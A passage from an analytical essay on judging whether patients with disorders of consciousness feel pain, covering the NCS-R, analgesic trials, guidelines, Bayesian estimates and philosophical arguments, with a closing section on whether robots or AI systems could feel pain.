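The higher scores do not show that the personalised stimuli hurt more or identify pain more accurately. The team chose each stimulus because it produced high scores, which gave the personalised stimuli an advantage over the nail press. The study also had no harmless comparison, such as gently moving a limb that does not seem to hurt. Opening a clenched hand stretches stiff muscles and may set off reflexes that a nail press does not. Formisano and colleagues support the new method by citing the correlation between its scores and the CRS-R, but the CRS-R measures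 consciousness, and at the start of the study it correlated slightly better with the nail-press scores than with the personalised ones (0.48 compared with 0.39).

### Pain that no examiner triggers

A personalised stimulus helps only if touching or moving the patient makes the pain worse. Contrada and colleagues list constipation and a blocked urinary catheter among the possible causes of distress, and moving a limb might not provoke pain from either. They also distinguish two types of pain that can occur without injury to the tissue that hurts. Neuropathic pain comes from damage or disease in the nerves or brain pathways that carry sensation. In nociplastic pain, the nervous system processes signals abnormally, but doctors can find no tissue damage and no lesion in those pathways.

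A stroke can cause both numbness and neuropathic pain in the same arm. A patient with this combination might not react to a press on a finger that already hurts. Doctors usually look for neuropathic pain by asking people to describe what they feel, but patients with disorders of consciousness can't do this. As of 2023, no study had addressed how to assess neuropathic pain in these patients, according to *Assessment and management of pain/nociception in patients with disorders of consciousness*.

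If constant pain shows in a patient's behaviour, the usual comparison may count it as an error. In the full sample of Lejeune and colleagues, 26 of the 125 patients scored 2 or more at rest. The analysis treats all 26 as false alarms because these scores came before the noxious stimulus, pressure on a fingernail. Some of these patients may have been groaning or grimacing out of habit or by reflex, but others may have been in pain. A cutoff that excludes more of them looks more specific, even if it misses people in constant pain.

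## Whether pain relief lowers the score, and when to give it

Painkillers reduce the pain people report, so if a patient's grimaces and groans come from pain, a painkiller should reduce them too and lower the NCS-R score. Researchers from Liège have tested this twice, with different results.

### Lower scores during treatment

Chatelle, De Val and colleagues (2016), in *Is the Nociception Coma Scale-Revised a Useful Clinical Tool for Managing Pain*, studied 39 patients with fractures, pressure ulcers, spasticity or other conditions likely to hurt. They scored each patient during nursing care, once before and once during treatment with painkillers tailored to that patient. Before the study, 23 patients had received no painkillers, and the other 16 were already receiving some, which staff then adjusted.

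NCS-R totals fell during treatment, and so did the motor, verbal and facial subscores. The team found no change on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a quick measure of eye opening, speech and movement. Some painkillers are sedating, and a sleepy patient moves and groans less, so a drug that had only made the patients much drowsier should have lowered both scores. The Glasgow Coma Scale is coarse, however, and could miss a smaller loss of alertness.

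The study had no placebo, and the staff knew when patients were receiving treatment. An examiner who expects relief may score a doubtful twitch of the mouth as a reflex (1 point) when they would have scored it as a grimace (2 points) before treatment. Patients were also always scored before treatment first, then during it. Because they were in acute care, where wounds heal and people get used to being washed and turned, some scores might have fallen without any drug.

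### A trial with a placebo

Five years later, in *Evaluation of the effect of analgesic treatment on signs of nociception-related behaviors*, Bonin, Binda Fossati and colleagues reported a trial designed to rule out these explanations. They began with 18 patients: 14 in MCS, two in UWS and two who had emerged from MCS. An examiner scored the patients after taps on the hand, after a nail press, and during 15 minutes in which a physiotherapist moved their arms and legs and held each stretch for 30 to 90 seconds. Scores during physiotherapy were higher than those after the taps and not detectably different from those after the nail press.

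Fifteen patients showed what the team called signs of potential pain. Four qualified by scoring 5 or more during physiotherapy, and the other 11 by scoring at least as high during physiotherapy as after the nail press, although at one point the paper describes all 15 as scoring 5 or more. The second criterion is lenient, because a patient who scored 1 both times would meet it. One of the three patients who did not qualify never had an NCS-R assessment.

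Scheduling clashes kept five of the 15 patients out of the trial. The other ten received a painkiller on one day and a folic acid capsule on another, in random order and at least half an hour before the assessment. Neither the patients nor the investigators knew which was which. In this crossover design, each patient serves as their own comparison. The design may also make recruitment easier, because families are often reluctant to accept a 50% chance that their relative will receive only a placebo, as the American Academy of Neurology (2018) notes.

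The painkillers had no detectable effect on scores during physiotherapy or after the nail press. During physiotherapy, two patients scored lower with the drug than with the placebo, four scored higher, and four scored the same.

With so few patients, the trial could have detected only a strong and consistent effect. If a drug does nothing, a score that changes is as likely to rise as to fall. Six scores changed, and the probability that all six would move in the same direction by chance is

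2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03

That is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If five had fallen and one had risen, the p-value would have been about 0.22. The team used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which treats the drug and placebo scores as if they came from different people and so loses the main advantage of a crossover. But a better test would not have found a benefit in these data, because more scores rose than fell.

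The treatment was also fairly weak. Bonin and colleagues write that most patients received paracetamol, although their table lists it for only five of the ten. Three others received tramadol, a weak opioid, and two received oxycodone, a strong one. Five patients were already taking painkillers, so for them the trial tested a dose added to their usual drugs. Anyone already on a weak opioid was supposed to move to a strong one, but two patients on tramadol apparently just received more of it. Each patient had a single dose by mouth or feeding tube, and nobody adjusted it to the response.

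The stimulus may not have been the same on both days either. The physiotherapist moved each joint as far as it would go. If a painkiller helped a patient to relax, the physiotherapist could have stretched the limb further on the drug day, and the stronger stretch could have cancelled out the relief. Bonin and colleagues mention this possibility.

| | 2016 study | 2021 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 39, in acute care | 10, from three months to eight years after injury |
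| Comparison | Before treatment | Placebo |
| Blinding | None | Patients and investigators |
| Drugs | Tailored to each patient | One dose of paracetamol (5 patients), tramadol (3) or oxycodone (2) |
| Scored during | Nursing care | Physiotherapy, taps and a nail press |
| NCS-R | Fell | No detectable effect |
| Level of consciousness | No change on the Glasgow Coma Scale | No change on the CRS-R |

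The 2021 trial was better designed, but it was too small and its drugs too mild to overturn the earlier result. The fall in scores in the 2016 study may have come from stronger, better-chosen treatment or from the examiners' expectations. A larger blinded trial with adjusted doses could distinguish between these explanations.

### What a fall in the score would mean

Even if such a trial found a clear fall in scores, it would not prove that the patients had felt pain, because painkillers also act on nociception. Opioids weaken the signal in the spinal cord and act on brainstem regions that suppress it further. Anaesthetists rely on this effect when they give an opioid to an unconscious patient to limit the body's reaction to a surgical cut.

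A patient who feels nothing could therefore also score lower after an opioid. Suppose, as an invented example, that the score falls in 70% of patients who are in pain and 60% of those with only nociception. A fall would then raise a 50% probability of pain to just 54% (0.7 / 1.3). A drug that changed the experience without acting on the spinal cord or brainstem would give stronger evidence of felt pain, but common painkillers are not that selective.

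A score that does not fall after pain relief is also weak evidence against pain, because the dose may be too low or the drug may be the wrong kind. Contrada and colleagues recommend matching the drug to the likely mechanism, with paracetamol, anti-inflammatory drugs or opioids for pain from tissue damage, certain antidepressants or gabapentin-like drugs for nerve pain, and baclofen or botulinum toxin for spasticity. Paracetamol does not loosen stiff muscles, and all 15 patients with signs of potential pain in the 2021 study had spasticity, which was severe in at least one joint in 13 of them.

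The scale may also miss relief that does occur. It does not account for how long a grimace lasts, so a drug could considerably shorten a patient's distress without changing the total score. Bonin and colleagues suggest that future studies record how long the signs last. Researchers could also test people who have emerged from MCS and can answer questions reliably, to see whether the score falls when they report relief.

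Giving a painkiller as a test is more useful for the narrower purpose of working out why a patient groans all day. The groaning may be a response to a noxious source, or it may come from agitation or reflex. Contrada and colleagues recommend scoring such patients before and after a painkiller to help distinguish these cases. If the groaning stops after each dose and returns as the drug wears off, a noxious source is more likely, and staff have a reason to look for it.

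Comparing one drug day with one placebo day is not enough to tell whether a painkiller helps a particular patient. In the 2021 trial, a doctor who did this would have concluded that four of the ten patients were worse off with the painkiller. Repeating the comparison gives stronger evidence. If the scorer does not know which days are drug days, and the drug day has the lower score in all five pairs, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 32.

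### A scale built to ignore consciousness

One difficulty with the NCS-R is that its scores depend on both nociception and consciousness. The Brain Injury Nociception Assessment Measure (BINAM) is an attempt to separate the two, according to a page of the same name from MossRehab, the American rehabilitation centre that developed the measure with a hospital in Copenhagen.

Whyte, Poulsen and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a Measure of Nociception for Patients with Severe Brain Injury*, started from 15 items and avoided any that seemed to require conscious processing. On two days, they rated noncommunicative patients with traumatic brain injuries during four activities they expected to differ in discomfort. They gave paracetamol on one of the days, chosen at random.

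The team then used Rasch analysis to test whether the items behave like measures of a single quantity. If they do, a patient with more of that quantity should be more likely to score on every item. The team dropped five items that fitted poorly. The remaining ten cover facial expression, posture, aimless movements, simple sounds, and bodily signs such as pupil size, skin colour, heart rate and blood pressure. Scoring takes about ten minutes and still works if some information is missing.

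BINAM scores were higher during the more uncomfortable activities and lower with paracetamol. They had little relation to how conscious or agitated the patients were. In the 2021 trial, by contrast, the painkillers, half of them paracetamol, did not lower the NCS-R. The simplest explanation for the difference is sample size, as the BINAM study had 157 patients, according to Contrada and colleagues. The bodily signs scored in the BINAM may also respond to changes that the NCS-R does not detect. But paracetamol also lowers fever, and this can slow the heart and change skin colour, so part of the fall in BINAM scores may have been unrelated to nociception.

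If the results hold up, the BINAM is a better measure of nociception than the NCS-R but no better a measure of felt pain, because its developers chose items on which an unconscious patient can score. A lower BINAM score after paracetamol therefore suggests that the drug reduced nociception, whether or not the patients felt anything. Two patients with the same score, one in UWS and one in MCS, may have similar nociception but very different chances of being in pain. MossRehab says other researchers still need to replicate the findings in new patients.

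### Watching for changes in one patient

Instead of a fixed threshold for treatment, Chatelle and colleagues recommended in 2018 that staff score each patient regularly and look for three things:

1. a rise in the patient's scores over time, which may indicate a medical complication or a new painful condition;
2. a rise during care that might hurt, such as washing or moving a limb;
3. a score during such care that is at least as high as the patient's score after a nail press.

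This approach suits patients who cannot reach a high total. The patient who can move only her face, for example, might score 0 at rest, 2 when she grimaces after a nail press, and 2 whenever a nurse turns her onto her left side. She would never meet a cutoff of 4 or 5, but turning her evidently has an effect similar to that of a known noxious stimulus, so someone should examine her left hip. *Assessment and management of pain/nociception in patients with disorders of consciousness* reports that some nurses who had used the scale thought a cutoff underestimates how many patients are in pain.

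A patient who scores 0 both during care and after a nail press technically meets the third criterion, so it is meaningful only alongside the second. A rise over several weeks may reflect recovery rather than pain, since scores tend to be higher in patients who have moved from UWS to MCS. Staff can partly distinguish the two by repeating the CRS-R. If a patient's score doubles overnight and nothing else about their behaviour has changed, a blocked catheter or a new fracture is more likely than recovery of consciousness.

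### What the guidelines advise

The American guideline's summary advises clinicians to always assess and treat pain, but the recommendation itself is a little narrower. It advises them to look for evidence of pain or suffering and to treat "when there is reasonable cause to suspect that the patient is experiencing pain", whatever the patient's level of consciousness. It also advises them to tell families that nobody knows how much pain or suffering these patients experience.

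What counts as "reasonable cause" can depend on the clinician's beliefs. A doctor who is sure that patients with UWS feel nothing may never find a cause reasonable. In 2009, Demertzi and colleagues surveyed medical and paramedical professionals across Europe and reported different beliefs about pain in the vegetative and minimally conscious states. If treatment depends on such beliefs, two patients with the same fracture and the same grimace may receive different care because of their diagnosis or the clinician on duty.

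British guidance allows less of that discretion. In *The clinical management of people with PDOC* (prolonged disorders of consciousness), published in 2020, the Royal College of Physicians advises staff to monitor every patient for signs of pain and manage it appropriately. During all care, staff should also act as if the patient were aware and explain what they are doing. But the college also wants doctors to review all drugs every four to eight weeks, especially those that may reduce awareness, including opiates. It acknowledges that its advice rests mainly on consensus, because there is no good evidence on how often these patients have pain or most other complications, or on how to treat them.

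Contrada and colleagues recommend a precautionary principle, under which clinicians assume that pain is possible while they are uncertain. This means first looking for causes that staff can remove, such as an awkward position, and keeping painful procedures to a minimum. If a drug is necessary, they advise raising the dose gradually and watching its effect on alertness. Italian law requires proper pain treatment, according to *Pain in Persons with Disorders of Consciousness*.

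### The cost of each mistake

If staff leave real pain untreated, a patient may suffer for months without being able to ask for help. Persistent pain may also slow recovery. Contrada and colleagues write that it can worsen spasticity, limit patients' ability to take part in therapy and trigger surges in heart rate and blood pressure. Undertreatment seems to be common. In the 2016 study, 59% of the patients had been receiving no painkillers despite a condition likely to cause pain, and in 2021 the same was true of ten of the 15 patients with signs of potential pain.

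Needless treatment also does harm. Opioids can cause sedation and constipation, which is uncomfortable. A sedated patient may fail to follow a command or track a mirror, so an examiner may diagnose UWS in someone who is minimally conscious. This error could affect both rehabilitation and decisions about withdrawing life-sustaining treatment. Giacino and colleagues cite a study of severe traumatic brain injury in which 70% of the deaths in hospital were associated with such withdrawal.

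The two drug studies are somewhat reassuring about sedation. Painkillers did not detectably lower Glasgow Coma Scale scores in the 2016 study, and no patient's diagnosis differed between the drug day and the placebo day in the 2021 study. But one dose in ten patients is weak evidence about strong opioids given over several weeks. Pain may also hide awareness, in which case relieving it could make the diagnosis more accurate. Doctors can reduce the conflict between relieving pain and assessing awareness by starting with a drug that does not sedate, and by scheduling the CRS-R for after any sedating drug has worn off.

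A simple formula shows how the costs affect the decision. Let p be the probability that the patient is in pain, B the benefit of treatment if so, S any benefit it has whether or not the patient feels anything, and C its harm. Treatment is worthwhile when

p × B + S > C

If a drug's only benefit is to relieve felt pain, S is 0. If relief would be worth 20 times the harm of a course of paracetamol, paracetamol is worthwhile whenever the probability of pain is above 5%. If relief would be worth only four times the harm of a sedating opioid, the probability has to be above 25%. These ratios are invented, and the thresholds assume that the drug works. If it has only a 50% chance of working, the thresholds double to 10% and 50%. The same score can therefore justify giving paracetamol but not an opioid, which is another reason why no single NCS-R cutoff can be used to decide treatment.

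When S is larger than C, the probability of pain doesn't affect the decision to treat. A broken arm needs a splint and a blocked catheter needs clearing even if the patient feels nothing. In the first weeks after an injury, MossRehab considers finding and managing noxious conditions a priority "regardless of the patient's subjective experience". Pain relief can also be justified this way if it limits a stress response that would harm the body. Moving a stiff limb more slowly and telling the patient beforehand take so little effort that even a very small chance of pain justifies them.

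When a drug would help only if the patient feels pain, the doctor needs only a rough estimate of how likely that is. For most patients in MCS, and for many in UWS with an obvious injury, that estimate is probably high enough to justify a trial of paracetamol. Strong opioids need a better reason, such as a serious injury or clear distress that milder drugs have not relieved. If an adequate dose changes neither the patient's behaviour nor their tolerance of care, the case for continuing it is weaker, and the doctor should look again for a cause the drug does not treat.

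## The argument from a high score to felt pain

When a patient grimaces and reaches for a pressed finger, most people would conclude that the press hurt. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The noxious stimulus caused the response.
2. In people, such responses normally accompany felt pain.
3. This patient's injury has left intact whatever links the response to the pain.
4. So the patient probably feels pain.

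The scale supports only premise 1. Patients score much higher after a press than after a tap, so a high total is good evidence that the press caused the response. But premise 1 can be false for an individual patient, as it may have been for the one who scored 5 both at rest and after a nail press.

### What the other premises need

The evidence for premise 2 comes from people who can report pain. People who grimace and pull a hand away from a hard nail press usually say that it hurt, but so do nearly all of those who don't grimace. So in healthy people, the press alone is enough to predict pain, and the grimace adds very little to the prediction.

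Premise 3 is the main difficulty, because pain and a response can be linked in two ways. The stimulus may cause pain, which then causes the response, as presumably happens when someone says "that hurts". Or the stimulus may cause the pain and the response by separate routes, as when a spinal reflex jerks the hand away. In the second case, an injury can eliminate the pain but leave the response. Grimaces and cries could fit either pattern, depending on whether feeling arises in the brainstem or requires the cortex.

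Farah (2008), in *Neuroethics and the Problem of Other Minds*, describes an experiment in which rats had to choose between staying in the dark, which they generally prefer, and avoiding electric shocks to their feet. All the rats pulled back the shocked foot, but those with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex were more willing to put up with shocks to stay in the dark, as if the shocks bothered them less. Scoring only the withdrawal would have shown no difference between these rats and the others.

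Some items on the NCS-R offer evidence for premise 3, because reaching accurately for the finger or saying a word suggests that much of the cortex still works. The total score does not provide this evidence, since a decerebrate cat could score 6.

If doctors could establish premise 3 another way, they would hardly need the score to know that a hard press hurts, but they could use it to find out when the patient is in pain. The scale is better suited to this than to showing that a patient can feel pain at all.

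### The argument from analogy

Philosophers have long asked how anyone can know that other people have minds. Descartes, Locke and Mill discussed an answer based on analogy, which Farah illustrates with a stubbed toe. When I stub my toe, I feel pain and say "ouch". When Joe stubs his toe and says "ouch", I infer that he feels pain too.

Farah objects that the argument assumes what it was supposed to show, that behaviour and feeling go together in Joe as they do in me. Joe could be acting, in which case he would show the behaviour without the feeling.

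One reply is that the assumption has independent support, because Joe and I inherited the same kind of nervous system. Shea and Bayne (2010) make a similar point about human beings in *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness*. Properties that occur together in one member of a species probably occur together in the others, because they all descend from a recent common ancestor. It would be odd if the same injury produced the same cry in both of us but hurt only me.

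This reply is good for Joe but much weaker for a patient with UWS, whose injury has made their brain different from mine. The analogy supports premise 2 but assumes premise 3. The patient's past helps a little, because grimacing and pain presumably went together in this person before the injury. Whether grimacing still accompanies pain depends on what the injury destroyed.

### Farah's case for brain evidence

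Farah compares behaviour to an indicator light on a machine. The light can fail while the machine is running, and someone can switch it on by other means when the machine is off. Likewise, pain and grimacing can each occur without the other.

Farah thinks brain activity is a different kind of evidence. According to identity theories, mental states are brain states. According to a weaker view, mental states "supervene" on physical states, so two people cannot differ mentally without also differing physically. On either view, if Joe's brain were in exactly the same state as mine when I am in pain, Joe would be in pain too. Farah uses the anterior cingulate cortex as her example, partly because morphine and hypnosis act mainly there. People given either often report that a pain is still present but bothers them less. She concludes that we can be as sure that Joe is in pain as we are that his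 anterior cingulate is active.

That conclusion is too strong. The theories imply the same experience only if the two brains are the same in every relevant way, and a scan measures activity in one region. Similarly, water is H₂O, but a test that detects only hydrogen can be positive where there is no water. The anterior cingulate is also active without pain, for example when something catches a person's attention. Many functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, would add that activity in the same region might not be pain in a brain that has lost the connections around it.

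Farah anticipates part of this objection. She admits that neuroscientists do not know which brain states go with which mental states, although she has written as if they did. They also match the two largely by asking people what they feel, so brain evidence still depends on reports.

Her best reply is that these are gaps in knowledge, which research can narrow. If neuroscientists identified the complete brain state that pain consists of, finding it in a patient would settle whether the patient was in pain. Research on grimaces could not do that, because a grimace is never the pain itself. This seems right in principle, but it does not help a doctor today. For now, a scan is also indirect evidence of pain, though there are fewer causal steps between the pain and the scan than between the pain and a grimace.

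### Pain as part of a cluster of signs

Shea and Bayne propose a method for discovering which signs to look for. They compare consciousness to hepatitis C, which doctors at first knew only as a blood-borne hepatitis that was neither type A nor type B. Doctors diagnosed it from liver inflammation, the patient's history and the exclusion of other causes. Researchers later identified the virus that caused the inflammation, and laboratories can now test for it directly.

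Consciousness may be a natural kind, a category with an underlying nature that explains why its signs occur together. If so, researchers can start from familiar signs, such as speech and voluntary action, and look for others that go with them. Shea and Bayne call such a group a nomological cluster. Its signs must occur together more often than chance would predict, and finding some of them must make it reasonable to expect the rest.

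One proposed sign of consciousness is a form of learning. If a puff of air to the eye repeatedly follows a tone, people start to blink at the tone. When the puff comes while the tone is still sounding, they can learn this without being aware of the connection. When there is a short gap between the tone and the puff, healthy people seem to need that awareness. A patient who learned to blink despite the gap would give some evidence of being conscious, without having to speak or move a limb.

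A cluster for pain might include grimacing, reaching for the painful spot, a widespread cortical response and learning to avoid whatever hurts. So far, movements, grimaces and brain responses have mostly not correlated in patients. These signs do not meet even the first of Shea and Bayne's conditions in the patients for whom doctors most need them.

This may be because injuries remove the signs one at a time but leave the pain. Shea and Bayne recommend starting with a few well-tested signs and comparing healthy people who are awake, asleep or anaesthetised with patients in the vegetative state and with brain-injured people who are clearly conscious. They concede that the method would run into difficulty if the signs clustered in healthy people but not in patients in the vegetative state. Researchers would then have to study many other conditions, as well as infants and animals.

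Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) argue in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* that researchers should first validate a test where everyone agrees who is conscious, then extend it to the most similar groups, revising their confidence in it at each step. The NCS-R's developers started with patients who cannot report. Following the paper's approach would mean starting with healthy people who can say how much the press hurts, moving on to brain-injured people who have recovered speech, and only then testing patients in MCS and UWS.

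Bayne and colleagues argue that a sign discovered with the help of people's reports could eventually show that a silent patient is conscious. This answers the objection that researchers choose each sign because it accompanies what people report, so it might be evidence only of the ability to report. It would then not be evidence about someone who has lost that ability. Bayne and colleagues compare such signs to thermometers, which people first judged by whether they agreed with what felt hot or cold, but now use to correct those feelings.

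The reply works if a single underlying property explains the signs, as temperature does. Nobody has shown this for pain. A cluster of signs for consciousness in general would not be enough either, because a patient could be aware of the examiner's voice without feeling the pressure.

### Working the probabilities

Two numbers from Bonin and colleagues' study allow a rough calculation of how much a score of 5 or more should change the view of someone who starts with a 50% probability that the patient feels pain. The first is the chance of such a score if the patient feels pain, which can be approximated by the preprint's figure for MCS patients, 15 of 65 (23%). The second, q, is the chance of such a score if the patient feels nothing. Data from the 13 UWS patients with low brain metabolism allow q to be anywhere from 0 to about 21%.

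With equal starting probabilities, Bayes' rule gives:

Probability of pain after a score of 5 or more = 0.231 / (0.231 + q)

Probability of pain after a lower score = 0.769 / (0.769 + 1 − q)

| Chance of 5 or more without pain (q) | Probability of pain after 5 or more | Probability of pain after a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 43% |
| 1% | 96% | 44% |
| 5% | 82% | 45% |
| 10% | 70% | 46% |
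| 20.6% | 53% | 49% |

A high score could therefore be nearly conclusive or almost worthless as evidence of pain, and 13 patients are too few to tell which. The middle of the table is more plausible than either end. If every value of q seemed equally likely before the study, then after finding no high scores among 13 patients, the expected value of q is 1 in 15, or about 7%. A high score would then raise the probability of pain to 78%. A low score hardly changes the probability of pain in any row of the table.

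The calculation depends most on the assumption that all 65 MCS patients felt the press as painful. If 13 of them felt nothing and the 15 high scorers were all among the other 52, the chance of a high score with pain would rise to 29%. But if five of the high scorers were among the 13, high scores would be twice as common without pain (38%) as with it (19%), and a high score would be evidence against pain. The study's results are consistent with both cases.

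It also assumes that the 13 UWS patients felt nothing, which someone who thinks feeling arises in the brainstem would dispute. Another assumption is that the new patient resembles the people in the study. For a patient with UWS, 23% is probably too high, because the diagnosis rules out the top scores for movement and speech. Even for MCS, Bonin's thesis lowers the figure to 17%. With 17% and the highest value of q, a score of 5 or more would reduce the probability of pain from 50% to 45%.

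A doctor's initial estimate matters at least as much as the score. With q at 7%, a doctor who gives a UWS patient a 1% chance of feeling pain should move to about 3% after a high score, and one who starts at 90% should move to 97%. They would still disagree about as much as before, because they disagree mainly about what conscious pain requires.

### Acting on a realistic possibility

Birch (2024) argues in *The Edge of Sentience* that doctors can decide how to treat a patient without settling that disagreement. He defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. He calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to identify risks and design precautions.

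Birch thinks the theory that feeling arises in the midbrain has enough support to take seriously, though he is not convinced of it. Under that theory, a UWS patient may still be able to suffer after losing most cognitive abilities. He therefore proposes that when a patient with any disorder of consciousness shows a sign that staff would take for pain in a conscious patient, they treat it as a sign of pain and give pain relief. The argument at the start of this section would then need only a realistic possibility that premise 3 is true. Birch would also phase out the distinction between the vegetative and minimally conscious states in treatment decisions, which would leave no use for separate NCS-R cutoffs.

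British guidance advises staff to treat grimaces and moans as signs of discomfort until there is clear evidence to the contrary. Birch objects to this condition because nobody knows what such evidence would be.

The book opens with Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after brain inflammation at age 26. She later wrote that suction through her mouth had been frightening, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain. Her account shows how much harm can follow from wrongly assuming that an unresponsive patient feels no pain. It is less clear evidence about UWS itself, because it is hard to establish which weeks she was remembering. Shea and Bayne wrote in 2010 that no recovered patient had given a verifiable account of being conscious in the vegetative state.

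The treatment of newborns offers a closer parallel to the NCS-R. In 1985 a premature baby, Jeffrey Lawson, had hours of heart surgery with a paralysing drug but no anaesthetic. The anaesthesiologist told his mother that she had never been shown that premature babies feel pain. Two years later, American paediatricians and anaesthesiologists recommended anaesthesia for newborns. The research behind the change had measured nociception and stress, and the researchers Anand and Hickey acknowledged that it did not show whether newborns felt anything. Birch thinks the recommendation was right, and that a campaign by Lawson's mother was probably as necessary as the science. However, the case for anaesthesia also rested on the danger of the stress response to surgery.

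The strongest objection to Birch's rule is that opioids can do harm, yet he wants the rule applied without exceptions. He discusses a different risk, that families may feel false hope, and thinks doctors can manage it by communicating clearly.

His wider framework gives a better answer because it requires precautions to be proportionate to the risk. The rule requires staff to relieve apparent pain, but does not require them to start with a strong opioid. This makes the rule more reasonable, but doctors must again weigh probabilities and drawbacks whenever milder measures fail.

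### The same inference applied to machines

In Farah's example, Joe might also be a robot with no sensations. In 2008 she called this worry academic because no robot was human-like enough to fool anyone. Birch describes robotic patients at Imperial College London that show human expressions of pain when pressed, so that doctors can learn how much force to use. A robot that grimaced when pressed would score 2 on the NCS-R, which meets the 2018 cutoff.

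Premise 1 would be true of this robot, since the press caused the grimace. But the grimace comes from a program that matches facial expressions to pressure, and Birch sees no credible theory on which such a program is enough for feeling. Premise 2 is about people, and premise 3 assumes that a link between response and pain existed before the injury. Both premises rely on a shared biology that the robot lacks.

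Bayne and colleagues point out that a test's specificity depends on the population. Following a command is good evidence of consciousness in a brain-injured person, but an AI system might do it without being conscious. They would extend tests to AI only after validating them in groups closer to healthy adults. Shea and Bayne likewise expect their method to be extremely hard to apply to robots, because consciousness might take a different physical form in them.

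Systems trained on human writing raise a further difficulty, which Birch calls the gaming problem. Their training data contain many descriptions of pain and evidence of which ones people find convincing, so a language model can produce a persuasive report of pain whether or not it feels any. Even a model that kept mentioning its own misery when asked to write an advertisement would, in his view, provide only weak evidence of felt pain. The gaming problem removes verbal reports, the kind of evidence that pain researchers trust most in people, but it does not show that such systems feel nothing.

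A functionalist would reply that shared biology matters only as a clue to shared organisation. If pain depends on how a system processes information, a machine organised in the right way could feel it. One influential theory holds that information becomes conscious when a "global workspace" broadcasts it to many specialised processors. Birch reports that a working group he belonged to found no obvious technical barrier to building a minimal workspace of this kind in AI. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) proposes using indicators drawn from such theories to adjust estimates of how likely a particular system is to be conscious. These indicators concern a system's internal workings, so they should be harder to game than behaviour.

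Birch thinks the gaming problem would not arise for a neuron-by-neuron copy of an animal's brain, so the copy's pain behaviour should count as much as the animal's. That assumes the right organisation is enough for experience, which is disputed. A workspace alone would not produce pain either, because pain must be conscious and also feel bad.

If the functionalist is right, premise 3 is harder to assume for patients too. A person with UWS has human neurons, but the injury may have destroyed the organisation that once produced pain. Evidence about how the surviving parts of the brain work together would then matter more than the patient's human biology.
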